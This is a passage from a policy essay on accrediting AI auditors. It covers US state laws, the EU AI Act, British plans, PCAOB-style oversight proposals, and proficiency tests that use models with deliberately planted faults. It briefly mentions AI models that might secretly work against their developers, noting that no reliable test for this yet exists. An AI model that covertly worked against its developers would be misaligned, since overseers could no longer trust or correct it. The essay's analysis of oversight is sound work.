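SB 813 directs the agency to consider whether an IVO depends on the company in any way for its operations or management. This could be a problem for METR, which uses free credits from AI companies in its wider research. Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic to operate, although the agency would also have to consider how Accenture manages financial conflicts.

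An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or negotiating for such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply to the company a few days later.

All three laws let the audited company pay the auditor. The Illinois act and SB 813 rule out fees that depend on the result, while AB 1405 says only that reasonable pay for an audit isn't in itself a conflict. None creates a pooled fund or stops the company from choosing its auditor.

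### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are designated by a national authority. TÜV Rheinland held this status when it certified PIP's breast implants. Notified bodies can't have helped to design or market the system they assess, and they can't sell consultancy that would compromise their judgment.

Only some systems need a notified body. Many AI medical devices do, because medical-device law already requires one. A system that identifies people by their faces needs one unless its maker fully applies recognized standards. Hiring software counts as high-risk under the act, but its vendor assesses its own compliance, so a European job applicant can't assume that any outsider has examined it. The act's duties for hiring software were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

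Frontier developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The evaluators must be skilled in the relevant risk and in testing models, keep information secure and respect confidentiality. The code's definition of independence resembles SB 813's but also excludes financial dependence.

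No official body approves these evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. This means a shortage of evaluators can justify less evaluation. A recognized list of qualified evaluators would make it harder for a developer to claim that it had looked and found no one.

Britain has deliberately delayed accrediting AI auditors. In its September 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the government considered accrediting firms but judged the underlying standards too immature. It preferred to develop the profession first, through a consortium that would write a code of ethics and then work out what skills assurance providers need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This approach is slow, but it avoids officially approving firms before anyone knows what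 to test them on.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a more complete system, modeled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. A nonprofit body would set standards for frontier AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw accreditation after serious violations. A government would give final approval to the standards. As a nonprofit, the body could pay its staff more than a government would.

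The paper also proposes safeguards against capture. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the body, and people from outside both AI and auditing would have significant representation. Inspectors could ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an audit.

Accreditation would come in tiers. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and alignment. An organization would qualify through its accredited staff and its quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, and academics could take extra training to join the field. Without this flexibility, accreditation could easily exclude most of the people who currently know how to test frontier models.

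Accounting's limits on how much of a firm's income can come from one client would be hard to copy directly for AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take other kinds of client. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, so the paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but allowing other team members to hold it if they disclose it.

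Kalkar and colleagues put more weight on practical tests. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, in which examiners analyze samples for which someone else knows the correct answers. AI evaluators could take similar tests, hidden among their ordinary cases where feasible so that the evaluators couldn't make a special effort. The sample would be a model with deliberately planted faults.

A short test would pass many evaluators whom a longer one would fail. Suppose a model has ten planted faults and an evaluator must find eight to pass. An evaluator who typically finds 90% of such faults would pass about 93% of the time, but one who finds only 60% would still pass about 17% of the time. With 40 faults and the same 80% pass mark, the better evaluator would pass about 98% of the time and the weaker one only about 0.6%.

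Under this proposal, designation would cover only defined kinds of work. An IVO that evaluates AI tutors couldn't automatically assess cyberattack capabilities. If no single organization had all the necessary skills, several could work together, with one accountable for the result. The oversight body would examine a random sample of engagements, as well as high-stakes ones and those that attracted credible complaints. If the evidence didn't support an IVO's conclusion, the body would order new tests at the IVO's expense. It would stop giving new work to an IVO with serious or repeated faults, and revoke the IVO's designation if it still fell short.

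Both proposals come from people with a stake in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues include staff of several organizations that would seek accreditation, and Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation field. But both proposals would subject evaluators to stricter checks than they face now, so self-interest doesn't fully explain them.

### Which problems would accreditation solve?

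New York's hiring audits are a useful test of what accreditation could do, because their faults are well documented. A basic exam or an inspection of past reports would probably have caught the auditors who published impossible impact ratios. Accreditation could also have stopped employers from using one of their own departments as the independent auditor. An accreditor can enforce that rule across every engagement, while an applicant or employer sees only one report at a time.

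Accreditation would have done much less about the missing data, since even an excellent auditor can't calculate ratios for applicants who never stated their race or sex. It also wouldn't have made employers publish results they disliked. Solving those problems requires rules for the companies.

In frontier AI audits, an accreditor could have examined Accenture's partnership with Anthropic and METR's social ties, and required both organizations to keep certain people off the work. It could not have decided how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, or made Anthropic disclose evidence it was contractually allowed to redact.

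### What inspectors find in financial audits

Auditors who meet the entry requirements can still do inadequate audits. The PCAOB reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in at least one respect. For the four largest American firms, the 2024 figure was 20%.

An audit opinion can be correct even if the auditor did too little work to justify it, so these figures don't mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. The PCAOB selects many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate among all audits is probably lower.

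The figures are still sobering, because all of these firms were registered with the PCAOB, employed qualified accountants and worked under detailed standards. AI auditors have less detailed standards and less experience, so an inspector might easily find more faults in their work. Admission to a profession is weak evidence of the quality of any particular piece of work. Gujarat's environmental auditors also had to renew their certification every two years, and many still reported false readings.

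Some evidence suggests that inspection itself improves audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors whose countries let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors whose countries did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat when auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

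Auditors can also cheat the inspector. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and, through them and their contacts there, obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that it had used this information to alter past audit work, and that its staff had cheated on training exams. AI evaluation is a much smaller field, so inspectors would often know the people they inspect. An AI oversight body would need to choose cases unpredictably and limit how quickly its staff could move to the firms they inspect.

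### The missing methods

A more basic objection is that accreditation presupposes reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. An accreditor can check that an evaluator applies a method correctly, but that doesn't help if the method doesn't work.

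For decades, courts accepted testimony from trained forensic examiners who matched bite marks to suspects' teeth. In 2016, a council of scientific advisers to the US president reviewed the evidence and found that bite-mark analysis fell far short of scientific validity, a problem that better exams for the examiners wouldn't have solved.

The same could happen with an endorsement in alignment. It would show that an evaluator knew the current tests for whether a model might secretly work against its developers. But nobody has settled how to measure that, and a proficiency test can include only faults people already know how to plant, so an evaluator could find all of them and still miss the faults that matter.

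Kalkar and colleagues reasonably propose separating criteria that evaluators can already test from those that lack a reliable method, and introducing requirements for the second group only as methods develop. Where no validated method exists, the IVO would have to say so. Standards bodies and research institutes, rather than the evaluators, would run studies to establish which methods work.

### Gatekeepers and their stamps

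Accreditation can protect the firms that already have it. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that registering AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, but the enacted law lets the agency set fees up to its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors split the cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small firm selling reports at $499, as UMMRO does, would have to sell about 100 to 200 a year to cover the fee.

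Licensed accountants also receive special treatment. AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own, and it refers complaints against them to the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplication, and the accountants' rules are often stricter. But a good accountant isn't necessarily competent to test an AI model, and the accountancy board may not be well placed to judge that competence.

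Accreditation can entrench ideas as well as established firms. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and AI developers often share social networks and ideas about which risks matter. If people from the same circle write the accreditation exam, a candidate who knows more about discrimination in hiring than about rogue AI might fail because of the examiners' priorities rather than a lack of competence. Separate endorsements for different kinds of work would reduce this danger.

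Official recognition may also make a narrow finding look more important than it is. AB 1405 requires auditors to display their state registration number on all advertisements. It also requires the agency's website to state prominently that California doesn't endorse them. Customers who see the number in an advertisement may never see that statement. The state could fix this by requiring both in the same place.

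At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a registry of auditors was "premature" without objective standards for judging them, and would "breed distrust". Citizen Portal's report on the hearing also quotes a supporter, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who called the bill "a good first step". Bennett represented businesses that might have to pay for audits, but her objection is serious. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which comes from a very different position, also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

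Bennett's argument is stronger against a mark of quality than against a plain register. A register can record who audited whom, who paid and what complaints followed, even while experts disagree about methods. An oversight body also doesn't need a theory of AI safety to start checking reports for arithmetic errors, undisclosed conflicts of interest and conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

Full accreditation seems feasible first for auditors of hiring software, where an accreditor could give auditors a set of applicant records with known errors and check whether they find them. For frontier models, it would be better to accredit narrow skills as they become testable, such as measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests. A general title such as "accredited AI safety auditor" would imply a competence that nobody yet knows how to test.
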